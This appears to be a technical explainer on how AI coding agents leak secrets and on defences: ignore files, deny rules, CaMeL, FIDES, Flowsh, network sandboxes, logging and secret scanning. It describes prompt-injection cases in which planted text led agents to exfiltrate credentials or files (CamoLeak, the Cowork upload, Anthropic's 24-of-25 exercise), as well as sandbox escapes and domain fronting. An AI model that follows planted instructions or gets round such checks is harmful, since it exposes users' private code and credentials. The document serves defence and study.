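The security firm Lakera inspected about 46,500 new and updated npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Credentials appeared in 33 of the files, or about one in 13. Those files were in 30 packages, or about one in 1,550 of those inspected. *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (Williams, 2026) reported the finding in April and attributed it to Check Point, which owns Lakera.

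Some of the credentials were tokens for publishing npm packages. Attackers have used stolen tokens like these to release altered versions of Nx and Cline, so one leaked settings file could endanger everyone who installs the affected package. TechTalks calls all the credentials "live", but Lakera's own report doesn't go that far, and its list includes logins for test accounts on developers' own machines, which would be of little use to a thief.

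Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories and published its results in early November 2026. It found 104,185 copies of the settings file, and 1,122 of them (1.1%) contained at least one secret. Those 1,122 files held 1,379 different secrets in total. These figures come from an article in The Hacker News, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). News reports gave different totals, partly because some counted files and others counted secrets.

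The larger figure of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also covers other places. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mislabels the 1,122 files as secrets, but it provides the missing number: another 1,160 secrets in Git history, shared settings files and saved conversations with agents. Cornelißen gives the part from Git history. The figures then add up:

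| Where the secrets were | Number |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 |
| Git history only | 734 |
| Shared settings files and saved conversations | 426 |
| Total | 2,539 |

The 426 is the total minus the other two numbers. It includes secrets from 298 shared settings files, which teams commit on purpose so that everyone has the same setup. Keeping the local file out of Git would not have prevented those leaks.

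Of the 1,379 secrets in current files, 379 were database passwords, 43 were logins for public servers, and 23 were keys for Amazon's cloud. One of the most serious finds, according to Apiiro, was the owner password of a medical records database. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

Lakera found credentials in 7.7% of settings files on npm, about seven times the 1.1% that Apiiro found on GitHub. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that npm authors are more careless. Lakera's percentage is based on only 33 files and may include test logins that Apiiro would have left out. Npm authors also need a token to publish packages, which gives them one more secret to paste into a command. The amount of use matters too. In Apiiro's data, one in ten files larger than 8 KB contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

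Legit Security surveyed 154,420 editor extensions. The totals from these surveys shouldn't be added together, because the same project can appear on GitHub, on npm and in an extension marketplace.

Programmers also put secrets in the files they write for agents. Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in the instruction files that agents read at the start of every session. These keys enter the agent's context each time, and since the files are meant to be shared, developers have no reason to exclude them from Git.

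### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News to Apiiro's findings. He wrote that Claude Code had never removed secrets from commands, but that his team was looking into ways to prevent such leaks and planned to try basic secret scanning. As of November 8, Anthropic had not given a date for any change, according to Cornelißen.

Cherny also argued that Claude Code keeps its settings file out of Git when it creates the file, so these users must have created and committed it themselves. This doesn't follow, because the protection also fails when a folder becomes a repository later or moves to another computer. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as a co-author had changed the file. Apiiro takes this to mean that Claude often commits the file itself. A user may have told it to commit everything in the folder,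 but Claude Code's instructions for commits include a warning about other files that commonly hold secrets and not about its own settings file.

Cherny recommended auto mode, in which software, not the user, decides whether to run most commands. This should reduce the number of saved rules. But auto mode still asks the user about sensitive commands, which are the most likely to contain a password, and it can save the answer. Cherny replied "good catch" when a reader pointed out that these answers can still be saved.

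His other advice was to use a secret scanner, which would have caught most of these files, but two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files, or 19%. They mainly look for the typical formats of keys, so they can miss a made-up password that looks like an ordinary word.

Anthropic could have acted earlier. A user reported the problem on August 11, 2025, and a bot closed the report the following January after 60 days without activity. Users filed three more reports, and according to Apiiro, Anthropic didn't reply to any of the four.

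### Which figures outsiders can check

Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell protection against such leaks. Glow, for example, sells security software for employees' computers, and its report emphasises that companies can't find the problem by checking their GitHub organisation alone. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to look at how each company got them.

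Lakera's and Apiiro's counts of settings files are the easiest to check because the files are public. Anyone with enough time can search GitHub or download npm packages, although the results will change as owners delete files. ironPeak has published an open-source scanner for this purpose. Checking how many files contain real secrets is harder because someone has to decide whether a string is a password or a placeholder.

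Glow's laboratory test is also repeatable, at least while the same model and tools are available. But because Glow didn't name the organisations affected in its survey, outsiders can't repeat the survey, confirm the 93% figure or find out how many of the images were posted by people themselves.

It is unknown how many of the credentials work. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) notes that Apiiro didn't try any of them, because that would have meant logging in to other people's systems. One company that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live. TechTalks, writing about Lakera's study, knew of no public case of criminals harvesting these files on a large scale. Such theft could be hard to notice, though, because a thief who logs in with a valid password may look like the owner.

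## Limiting what the assistant reads, and what that costs

An agent can't leak a file it can't read, so the most direct defence is to let it read less. But it then also knows less about the project. A company deciding how much to withhold needs to know how much the extra code helps.

### What wider access is worth

Cursor measured part of this in 2025 by testing agents with and without semantic search, which uses embeddings to find code by its meaning. According to Cursor, the search made agents 12.5% more accurate at answering questions about a codebase. In a separate test on real users, people kept 0.3% more of the agent's code overall and 2.6% more in large codebases, according to ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025). The conference site AI Engineer says that "large" meant at least 1,000 files and that many requests don't need the search, so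 a small average can hide larger gains on those that do.

Cursor compared different ways for an agent to search a repository. An agent without semantic search can still look for exact words in the same files, so these figures don't measure the effect of denying an agent access to the repository.

GitHub's results are also mixed. Its cloud agent took 2% less time on tasks, with no change in quality, after it got semantic search in March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026). But GitHub reports that a better embedding model more than doubled the rate at which C# and Java developers accepted Copilot's code. Both companies sell the products they measured.

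More text in the context doesn't always help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction files that many projects now write for agents, which typically contain an overview of the repository and advice on tools and conventions. On 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects, files written by the developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by a model lowered it by 2%. Either change could be due to chance, and the overviews didn't help. The files raised the cost of a task by more than 20%, because agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring.

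The models in that study, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also mentions an earlier study in which context files made Codex agents more efficient, so the effect on cost isn't settled. Gloaguen and colleagues let every agent open the project's files, so their result suggests that an agent gains little from a summary of code it can explore. It doesn't suggest that the agent could do without the code.

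An assistant can have access to a whole repository without having all of it in its context. GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* gives an example of an agent asking for at most ten matches from a single folder. The agent can search everything, but only the matches enter its context and reach the model's provider. This limits what one careless comment can reveal. It gives little protection against an attacker who can steer the agent, because the agent can search for whatever is worth stealing, as Copilot did in the CamoLeak demonstration.

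### Ignore files and content exclusion

The simplest restriction is an ignore file, a list of files that a program should skip. Cursor does not index anything listed in the project's Git ignore file or in a separate Cursor ignore file, according to a copy of its documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Cursor also recommends ignoring large generated files because this makes searches more accurate, so some restrictions have no drawback.

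A file left out of the index is still on the disk, where a shell command can open it. Google's Antigravity had this problem when its file-reading tool applied the ignore file but its terminal did not. Ignore files also don't affect Git's history, so an agent that looks through past changes can still find anything committed before it was listed.

GitHub's content exclusion lets a company's administrators, on Business and Enterprise plans, list the files that Copilot should ignore. The Copilot software on each developer's machine fetches the list from GitHub and applies it. Copilot then makes no suggestions in those files and doesn't use them for chat answers, code reviews or suggestions in other files.

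GitHub documents several gaps. Exclusion doesn't apply to symbolic links (entries that point to a file stored elsewhere) or to repositories on remote file systems. The editor may also pass on information about an excluded file indirectly. If Ana excludes the file that contains a pricing formula, Copilot may still receive the names and data types of the file's functions, because the editor shows these wherever other code uses them.

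The largest gap in content exclusion was its lack of support for agents, the products that read the most files on their own. In August 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* still listed Copilot's command-line tool and the agent mode in code editors as unsupported. On September 2, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced support for the command-line tool and the Copilot app. It doesn't mention agent mode in editors, so a company that relies on exclusion should test it there with a harmless marked file.

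Before that change, a reply on Microsoft Tech Community advised developers to assume that an agent can read anything they can, and to keep sensitive data out of the project folder. That advice is sound, but environment variables, one of the suggested alternatives, are a poor place to keep secrets. The agent in the NordLayer case exposed live passwords by collecting environment variables.

### Rules that deny reading

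Claude Code lets users forbid particular actions. Anthropic's example settings block it from reading a project's environment file, which often holds passwords, and anything in a secrets folder. Claude Code itself enforces these rules. A company can put them in managed settings, which neither users nor repositories can override. The company can also make Claude Code ignore every permission rule except the company's own, which is useful when a hostile repository may include its own settings.

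Each rule covers only the tool and path it names. In Anthropic's example, the rules on reading files are separate from the rule that blocks a shell command. The agent may get around both with a short script that opens a protected file. Git can also print an old version of the file without touching the protected path.

A restriction enforced by the operating system is stronger, because it applies to every command and script the agent runs. In the simplest version, the agent's sandbox contains only the folders it needs. The developer can also withhold past commits by giving the agent a copy of only the current files. The agent then can't find out which change introduced a bug or why someone wrote a line the way they did.

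Asking the model not to open a file is the weakest option. Even if the model complies, the tool can still upload the file, as Grok Build did with a file its agent was told not to open.

### Limited tokens and separate sessions

Much private code is stored on a service such as GitHub rather than on the developer's computer, and an access token determines what the agent can reach there. The service checks the token on every request, so the same limit applies to every tool and command the agent uses with that token. A token with narrower access would have stopped the GitHub MCP demonstration.

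The token doesn't protect copies of other repositories already on the disk. It also doesn't help if the developer's own, broader login is stored on the same machine, where the agent's commands can use it. Limited tokens therefore work best in a container or on a separate machine that holds nothing else. Even there, the agent can normally read the permitted repository's whole history.

Developers can also handle strangers' contributions in a separate session, so that the strangers' text never shares a context with private material from earlier work. Usually no program enforces this, so it depends on the developer remembering to start a new session, or on a workflow that always starts one.

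Starting a new session also doesn't fully separate public work from private work, because the agent can still read the same disk. Claude Code, for instance, keeps notes between sessions in a memory folder unless the user turns this off. If the agent saved part of a stranger's text in a file on Monday, it may read that text again on Tuesday during private work. Full separation requires a new session in a folder that contains only the public code, with memory turned off.

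### CaMeL and the quarantined model

None of these restrictions help when the agent must read untrusted text to do its job. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting such an agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so it can't carry out any instructions the text contains.

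CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model first writes a plan for the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it and stores the answer in a variable whose contents the privileged model doesn't see.

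Suppose Ana asks the assistant to label the newest issue in her project. The plan is to fetch the issue, have the quarantined model choose a label, and apply it. If the issue contains a planted instruction to publish her planning note, it can at most change the label, because the plan has no step that opens the note.

An attacker may still do harm by changing a value, such as an email address the plan takes from a document. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it.

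*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without such policies in October, using a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, in which a main agent passes work to specialised ones. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the average share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. The benefit depended heavily on the model. For GPT-4.1, the share fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

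Every attack that still succeeded did so because the main agent pasted untrusted text into its instructions to another agent, which then treated that text as a request from its user. When the researchers made agents pass such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded. The same mistake is possible in coding tools that delegate work, such as Antigravity, which has a second agent for browsing. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also criticises CaMeL, because CaMeL's interpreter can go on treating a value as trusted when the value depends on an untrusted condition.

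CaMeL's main drawback is that it can't complete some tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the system the paper proposes. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller drop in task completion with the strongest models, though the privileged model still has to plan before it has seen any results.

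That is a serious problem for programming, where the next step often depends on the last error message. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), designs of this kind can't do a task at all if its steps come from untrusted text. An assistant built this way couldn't follow a stranger's setup notes, for example.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test to coding work. Its benchmark has 60 tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds along the way, and 20 of these involve managing GitHub repositories. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but none of the four models completed any task. Without any defence, the three commercial models completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks. Those models, including GPT-4o, are old, but a newer one would face the same restriction if it had to set its plan in advance. Another limitation is that the tasks involve managing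 projects rather than writing code.

### FIDES and labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES allows the agent to plan one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. If the agent produces *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

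readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

*z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.

Suppose only Ana and her colleague Ben may read the planning note, while anyone may read the stranger's pull request. Then only Ana and Ben may read a review based on both. The review is also untrusted, because a stranger wrote one of its sources.

FIDES checks these labels before every tool call. It allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. It allows data to be sent if every recipient is permitted to read it, or if no untrusted text has influenced the decision to send it. Ana's public review would fail both tests for sending, so FIDES would block it or ask her, without having to recognise the planted sentence or the secret name.

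If every untrusted document made the whole conversation untrusted, the agent would soon be unable to do much. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results into variables that the planning model can pass along without reading. It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about them, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no answer is too short to carry an instruction. The planning model can still read the full text if it has to, but FIDES then restricts what it may do.

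With these checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks in AgentDojo, compared with 152 against an unprotected agent. Using GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of the tasks, depending on which of the benchmark's four areas they came from. The unprotected agent completed 70% to 99%.

A later version reduces how often the agent needs the user's help. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tell the planning model about the labels and rules so it can look for a plan that doesn't break them. The user can also vouch for a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. With the model o4-mini, the new version completed 73.2% of AgentDojo's tasks with about 19 approvals in total, compared with 75.7% and about 37 approvals for FIDES. In a separate test on a simulated GitLab site, no attack succeeded and the agent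 needed no approvals, but its only tasks were posting comments or upvoting posts.

### A test in the terminal

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) extended the approach to shell commands, which coding agents rely on. Because it is hard to predict from a command's text which files it will open, Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox, records what it reads, and labels the results accordingly. It applies changes to files only after the command has finished, and only if the rules allow them or the user agrees. It checks each network request before sending it, because sent data can't be taken back. The labels stay attached to files across sessions, so a stranger's text that an agent saves on Monday is still untrusted when the agent reads it on Tuesday.

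The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. In one setting, the agent asked for approval whenever the defence couldn't guarantee that an action was safe, and in the other, nobody was available to give approval. They tested attacks separately, on office tasks and on sorting software issues. For these tests they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the planted text.

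| Set-up | Terminal tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Terminal tasks completed, without approvals | Successful attacks, without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 1.9% | 0 | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

With Flowsh, the assistant completed about ten percentage points fewer tasks than with full access, and some of that drop has little to do with security. Flowsh ends every process when a command finishes, so 21 of the 86 failures came from tasks that needed a program, such as a server, to keep running in the background. Completed tasks also took 17% to 34% longer, depending on the setting and type of task.

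These are the best results so far for a coding agent, but they probably overstate how well Flowsh would work in practice. In the terminal tasks, the researchers labelled the project's files as trusted and public, so there was hardly any private data to protect. A company's agent often reads private code and a stranger's bug report during the same task. The hardest office tasks were those that combined private and untrusted data. Flowsh completed 21 of 27 such runs with approvals and only 6 of 27 without.

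CaMeL and FIDES reliably stop attacks in published tests if the labels and rules are correct and agents don't pass untrusted text to one another as instructions. None of the published results here measures both attack success and task completion on the same programming tasks.

### One bug in two services

Suppose Ana's calendar program now has two parts. The calendar service, whose code is public, stores appointments. A private reminder service sends the emails, and its repository also contains her mail password. A user in London reports in a public issue that reminders arrive an hour late in summer. The calendar service sends "09:00" without a time zone, and the reminder service treats this as 09:00 UTC, which is 10:00 in London in summer.

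With full access, the agent can read both repositories, find and correct the mismatch, and test the services together. But it has also read a stranger's text in the issue, and it can post public replies. An instruction planted in that text could make it search for the mail password.

If Ana limits the agent to the calendar repository, it can see that the time has no time zone but not how the reminder service interprets that time. It might guess correctly and convert the time before sending it. Or it might add a time zone in a format that the reminder service can't read, and then no reminders would go out at all. Ana could prevent this by telling the agent which format the reminder service expects, but only if she already suspects that the format is the problem.

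With access on request, the agent starts in the calendar repository and asks to see the file in the reminder service that reads the time. Ana gives it read-only access to that one file. If the agent also asks for the folder with the mail password, she has good reason to question the request.

| Arrangement | What a planted instruction could expose | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Both repositories, their history and the mail password | Nothing that this bug requires |
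| Calendar repository only | Public code and anything secret left in its history | Check, change or test the reminder service |
| Access on request | The same, plus the files Ana has approved | Explore the private code freely, change it, or continue while Ana is away |

Access on request can cause the same confirmation fatigue as other approval prompts. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of the approved requests may well have been harmless. Asking for each file separately would add to the fatigue, while asking for whole folders would make each careless approval expose more files.

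Approval also doesn't make the file safe to publish. Once the agent has read it, private code and the stranger's text are in the same context, so the agent should lose the ability to post publicly for the rest of the session. FIDES would enforce this through its labels. Without such a system, Ana can have the agent draft its reply, then post it herself.

For a bug that a stranger reported, access on request seems worth the interruptions, since the fix needs only one private file. If Ana had found the bug herself, she could more reasonably give the agent both repositories, but not the mail password, as long as network limits kept it from contacting unknown servers. It could then look for causes that neither of them had thought of.

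## Limiting where the assistant can send data

Egress control restricts which network destinations a program may contact. If Ana's agent can't connect to a stranger's server, it can't send her private code there. This works even if nobody has noticed the planted instructions, and it can also stop the agent from sending data to the wrong place by mistake.

### How a sandbox controls the network

Claude Code's sandbox shows the usual design. Anthropic describes what happens when the agent runs a command inside it:

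1. The operating system starts the command without a direct route to the network. On Linux, the command gets a separate network with no connection to the real one. On macOS, the system blocks every connection except the one to a proxy.
2. The proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic, compares the name of the requested host, such as github.com, with lists of allowed and forbidden domains.
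3. If the domain is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its address and makes the connection. Otherwise it refuses, or waits while the user or a second model decides.

The operating system applies the same limits to every program that the command starts. If the agent runs a test script and the script starts a download tool, the tool has to use the proxy too. An approval prompt shows only the text of the command, which may not reveal what the script will do.

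The proxy looks up a domain name's address only after the name passes the check, and commands in the sandbox can't send lookups themselves. This blocks the method Rehberger demonstrated with Claude Code's network utilities.

### Why files and the network both need limits

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost any file on the computer, including files with credentials, but can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. With these settings, only the network limit stops a command from sending a server login key off the computer.

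The network limit in turn depends on the file limit. A command that could write anywhere might gain network access by changing a program or settings file that is later used outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore blocks changes to its own settings, even inside the project folder. Codex similarly protects its settings and Git's data, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher got a colleague to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude to send out the colleague's cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the colleague had entered the prompt, little indicated to Claude that someone else had written it. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions in Claude's environment could have prevented this,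 by blocking the transfer or keeping the credentials out of reach.

### What the vendors allow by default

According to *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now all have a built-in sandbox. But their network defaults differ. The table covers two of these products on the developer's computer and two agents that run in the cloud.

| Product | Default | Available changes | Main exceptions |
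|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | Sandbox off; when it is on, the list of allowed domains starts empty | Allow domains for a session or permanently, or refuse all others without asking | Web-fetching tool, MCP servers, hooks, and commands the user has excluded |
| Codex, local | Network off for commands; asks before running one that needs it | Allow all access, or use a proxy with a domain list | Full-access mode and web search |
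| Codex, cloud | Network on during setup, then off | Allow chosen domains or all of them; block most types of upload | Setup scripts |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on; GitHub's own hosts and common package sources allowed | Add addresses, remove the package sources, or turn the firewall off | MCP servers and setup steps |

Codex has the strictest defaults. On a developer's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and until then the main protection is approval by the user or a second model. Anthropic says Claude Code's cloud sessions run in separate virtual machines and start with limited network access.

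Turning on a sandbox doesn't always impose the limits a user might expect. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. In the mode that skips permission prompts, it also lets sandboxed commands contact domains outside the list, unless the user or company has chosen a strict list. This second gap is serious because people use that mode for unattended work. Companies can close both gaps through central settings.

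Similarly, a developer who only switches on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access, because the proxy that applies a domain list is a separate feature and is off by default. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still being tested, that combine file and network rules in one policy. The network stays off unless the profile enables it.

A company can set the firewall for Copilot's cloud agent across all its repositories at once, as GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April. By default, each repository still has its own setting, so one team can turn the firewall off while another relies on it.

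### Fewer prompts and fewer successful attacks

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Users had approved nearly all prompts, so many of those the sandbox removed probably offered little protection.

However, the 84% figure measures interruptions rather than leaks. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that sandboxed commands can skip the usual approval only in auto-allow mode. In that mode, nobody checks most commands before they run, so a mistake in the list of domains matters more.

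The Flowsh study measured security more directly. A standard sandbox stopped most attacks there, but the agent also completed fewer tasks.

### Allowed sites that can receive stolen data

An agent that uses a remote model has to connect to the model's provider. It often also needs a package registry, which distributes software components, and a code host such as GitHub. All three can receive data as well as send it.

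Codex's cloud version has a preset list of common development sites that includes github.com, gitlab.com and the registries npm and PyPI, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Outsiders can open accounts and publish material on all four. A proxy using a domain list can allow or block connections to GitHub, but it can't distinguish whose account will receive the data. In the PixelLeak cases, the developers' agents published screenshots on GitHub, so a list that allowed GitHub would not have stopped them.

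Anthropic encountered this problem with its own servers in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Someone outside the company reported an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder carried hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function.

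Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The company now thinks of an approved domain as a "capability grant", meaning that the agent gains every function available on that domain.

Some restrictions are narrower than a domain:

- GitHub lets administrators allow a single web address and the pages below it, such as one project's folder on a company server.
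- In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy checks Git traffic and lets the agent push only to the branch it is working on. If the repository is public, however, anything on that branch is public too.
- Codex's cloud version can block the request types that websites normally use to receive data. The agent can then still download packages. But a download request can itself carry information, as the flaw in Claude Code's approval of Hugging Face showed.

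Checking host names also has a technical weakness. Most web traffic is encrypted with a standard called TLS, and Claude Code's proxy normally sees only the host name that the program gives when it connects. Anthropic warns that a hostile program may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one, for example through a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check for this, but it can also read the passwords in that traffic.

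When her agent works on the time zone bug, Ana could block its commands from reaching GitHub. She would copy the text of the public issue into her request, let the agent change the files on her computer, then check the result and push it herself. A planted instruction could then no longer make the agent post the reminder service's code on GitHub by running a command, though the agent might still be able to post it with its other tools.

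### Tools and programs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's local sandbox covers shell commands, but not its web-fetching tool, hooks or local MCP servers. If Ana has connected a GitHub MCP server, the agent can still post a comment through it even if github.com isn't on the sandbox's allowlist. GitHub describes a similar limit for Copilot's cloud agent, whose firewall covers the commands the agent runs but not MCP servers or the steps that prepare its environment. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

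Users create further exceptions when something doesn't work. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code can ask to run it again outside. If Ana has already told it to always allow that command, it can do so without asking her. So a rule she made to avoid prompts for a download tool can also remove the tool's network limit. A strict mode turns off these reruns.

Programs outside a sandbox can weaken it too. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Pillar Security had found gaps between the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity and the trusted programs outside them. It also reported that Cursor and OpenAI had released fixes, while Google had left two Antigravity findings unpatched.

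One remedy is to run the whole agent, with its tools and local MCP servers, in a container or virtual machine, so that the network rules apply to all of them. The container still needs a connection to the model's provider, and it usually holds the agent's login. OpenAI warns that if someone turns off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including that login.

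*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes in which the agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) instead sends every command to a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user has allowed. Individual tools, such as an MCP server, can also have their own sandbox (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*). This is useful for a server that works with local files, but a GitHub server still needs access to GitHub.

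### What work suffers without a connection

The most common problem is that the agent can't download another library if it discovers halfway through a task that it needs one. It also can't read the library's current documentation online, so it may have to rely on what the model learned in training.

Tests against live services fail too. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that tests of a program using Alpaca's online service couldn't reach the server from Codex's cloud. Another user had similar trouble even with internet access allowed. A reply suggested that the program wasn't using the proxy, so adding a domain to the list isn't always enough.

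Anthropic lists many tools that don't work properly inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database programs ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. Docker, which runs containers, doesn't work at all. On macOS, neither do Git connections over SSH, a common way to log in to a code host. Users can get such commands to work by excluding them from the sandbox, but the commands then run with full access to files and the network.

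### Prepared environments and temporary access

Codex's cloud version makes it more practical to block internet access by splitting each task into two phases. During setup, scripts can use the internet to install the packages the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets that the user configured for setup, and the agent starts work offline. This suits projects whose requirements are known in advance, but it helps less with tasks such as trying out several new libraries.

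The setup phase remains a risk because it combines secrets, internet access and other people's code. A malicious package like the altered versions of Nx could steal the secrets before the agent starts. A company can reduce this risk by installing only package versions it has checked and leaving out any secret that setup doesn't need.

A company can also keep approved packages on its own server. GitHub gives an internal package registry as an example of an address to add to Copilot's list. The agent can then install packages without access to the public registries, though someone has to keep the collection up to date.

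By default, Codex looks up documentation in an OpenAI-maintained index of web pages instead of opening live pages. Reading an indexed page sends no request to the original site, so an attacker who runs that site can't collect data this way. The page may still contain planted instructions, and the index may not have the newest documentation.

Temporary access is useful when a task needs a domain that nobody anticipated. In Claude Code, a user can allow a new domain for the current session only. In auto mode, the agent can list the hosts a command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. If that model approves, access lasts only while the command runs. This gives an attacker less time to misuse the connection, but the second model can make mistakes, and even a short connection is long enough to send a password.

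For Ana's bug, the agent needs no live connection once the packages are installed. She can run both services on test data inside the sandbox and have the reminder service write its emails to a file. She only needs the real email provider for a final test, which she can run herself.

### What logs can show after a leak

After a suspected leak, a company needs to know what data left, where it went and which credentials to replace. A network log can show the time and destination of each transfer, and often the amount of data. A log of the agent's actions can show which files it read and which commands it ran. If the agent opened a settings file and contacted an unfamiliar host a minute later, the company has good reason to replace the passwords in that file.

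The products differ in what they record:

- When the firewall blocks Copilot's cloud agent, a warning in the pull request shows the address and the command. This reveals failed attempts, while a leak to an allowed site produces no such warning.
- Codex can export records of requests, approval decisions and tool results, including a short piece of each result. The user has to turn this on, and by default the records omit the text of prompts.
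- Anthropic says it logs all operations in Claude Code's cloud sessions.

OpenAI keeps these records for its own use of Codex, so that its security staff can explain what an agent did. Detailed logs are more helpful in an investigation, but they can also contain source code and passwords, which can leak from the logs too.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt encrypted traffic can record that the agent connected to GitHub, but not whether it uploaded a bug fix or a customer list. Companies can replace Claude Code's proxy with one that decrypts and records traffic. Programs in the sandbox have to accept the new proxy's certificate, and the new proxy has to do its own filtering because Claude Code's domain list no longer applies to traffic sent through it. Even a decrypting proxy can't read data that a program encrypted before sending, as ZCode did with its archives.

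Even when traffic to a trusted service can be read, it is hard to tell whether it is leaking data. The CamoLeak attack sent data through GitHub's own image proxy in individually harmless requests. Anthropic notes that once planted text has made an agent leak data, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. It therefore recommends checking tool results before the model reads them, although this takes time and will miss some attacks.

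Strong isolation can also make monitoring harder. Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine that kept out the security software companies install on employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If the available records don't show what data left, the safest course is to replace every credential the agent could have read.

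## Finding, masking and replacing secrets

After a leak, a team can replace credentials faster if it knows where they all are. Secret scanning, an automatic search for credentials in code, history, files or messages, can locate them and can also stop some from leaking.

### How a scanner recognises a secret

The most reliable clue is a known format. Many services give their keys a fixed prefix and length, and GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for keys from particular services. Other keys stand out because they look random. Scanners often measure this with Shannon entropy:

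H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is one character's share of the string, and the sum covers each distinct character. A string of 16 different characters scores 4 bits per character, while "bluebell" scores about 1.9.

Scanners also look for words such as "password" near a possible secret. For some types of key, they can check with the issuing service whether the key still works.

Suppose Ana uses an invented email service whose keys all start with "cmail_". A scanner that checks for known formats, randomness and nearby words might treat three lines of her code like this:

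| Line | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `key = "cmail_8sK2vQ9xT4bL7nZ1"` | A working key | Caught, because the format is known |
| `connect("ana", "bluebell")` | A working password | Missed |
| `password = "your-password-here"` | A placeholder from a guide | False alarm |

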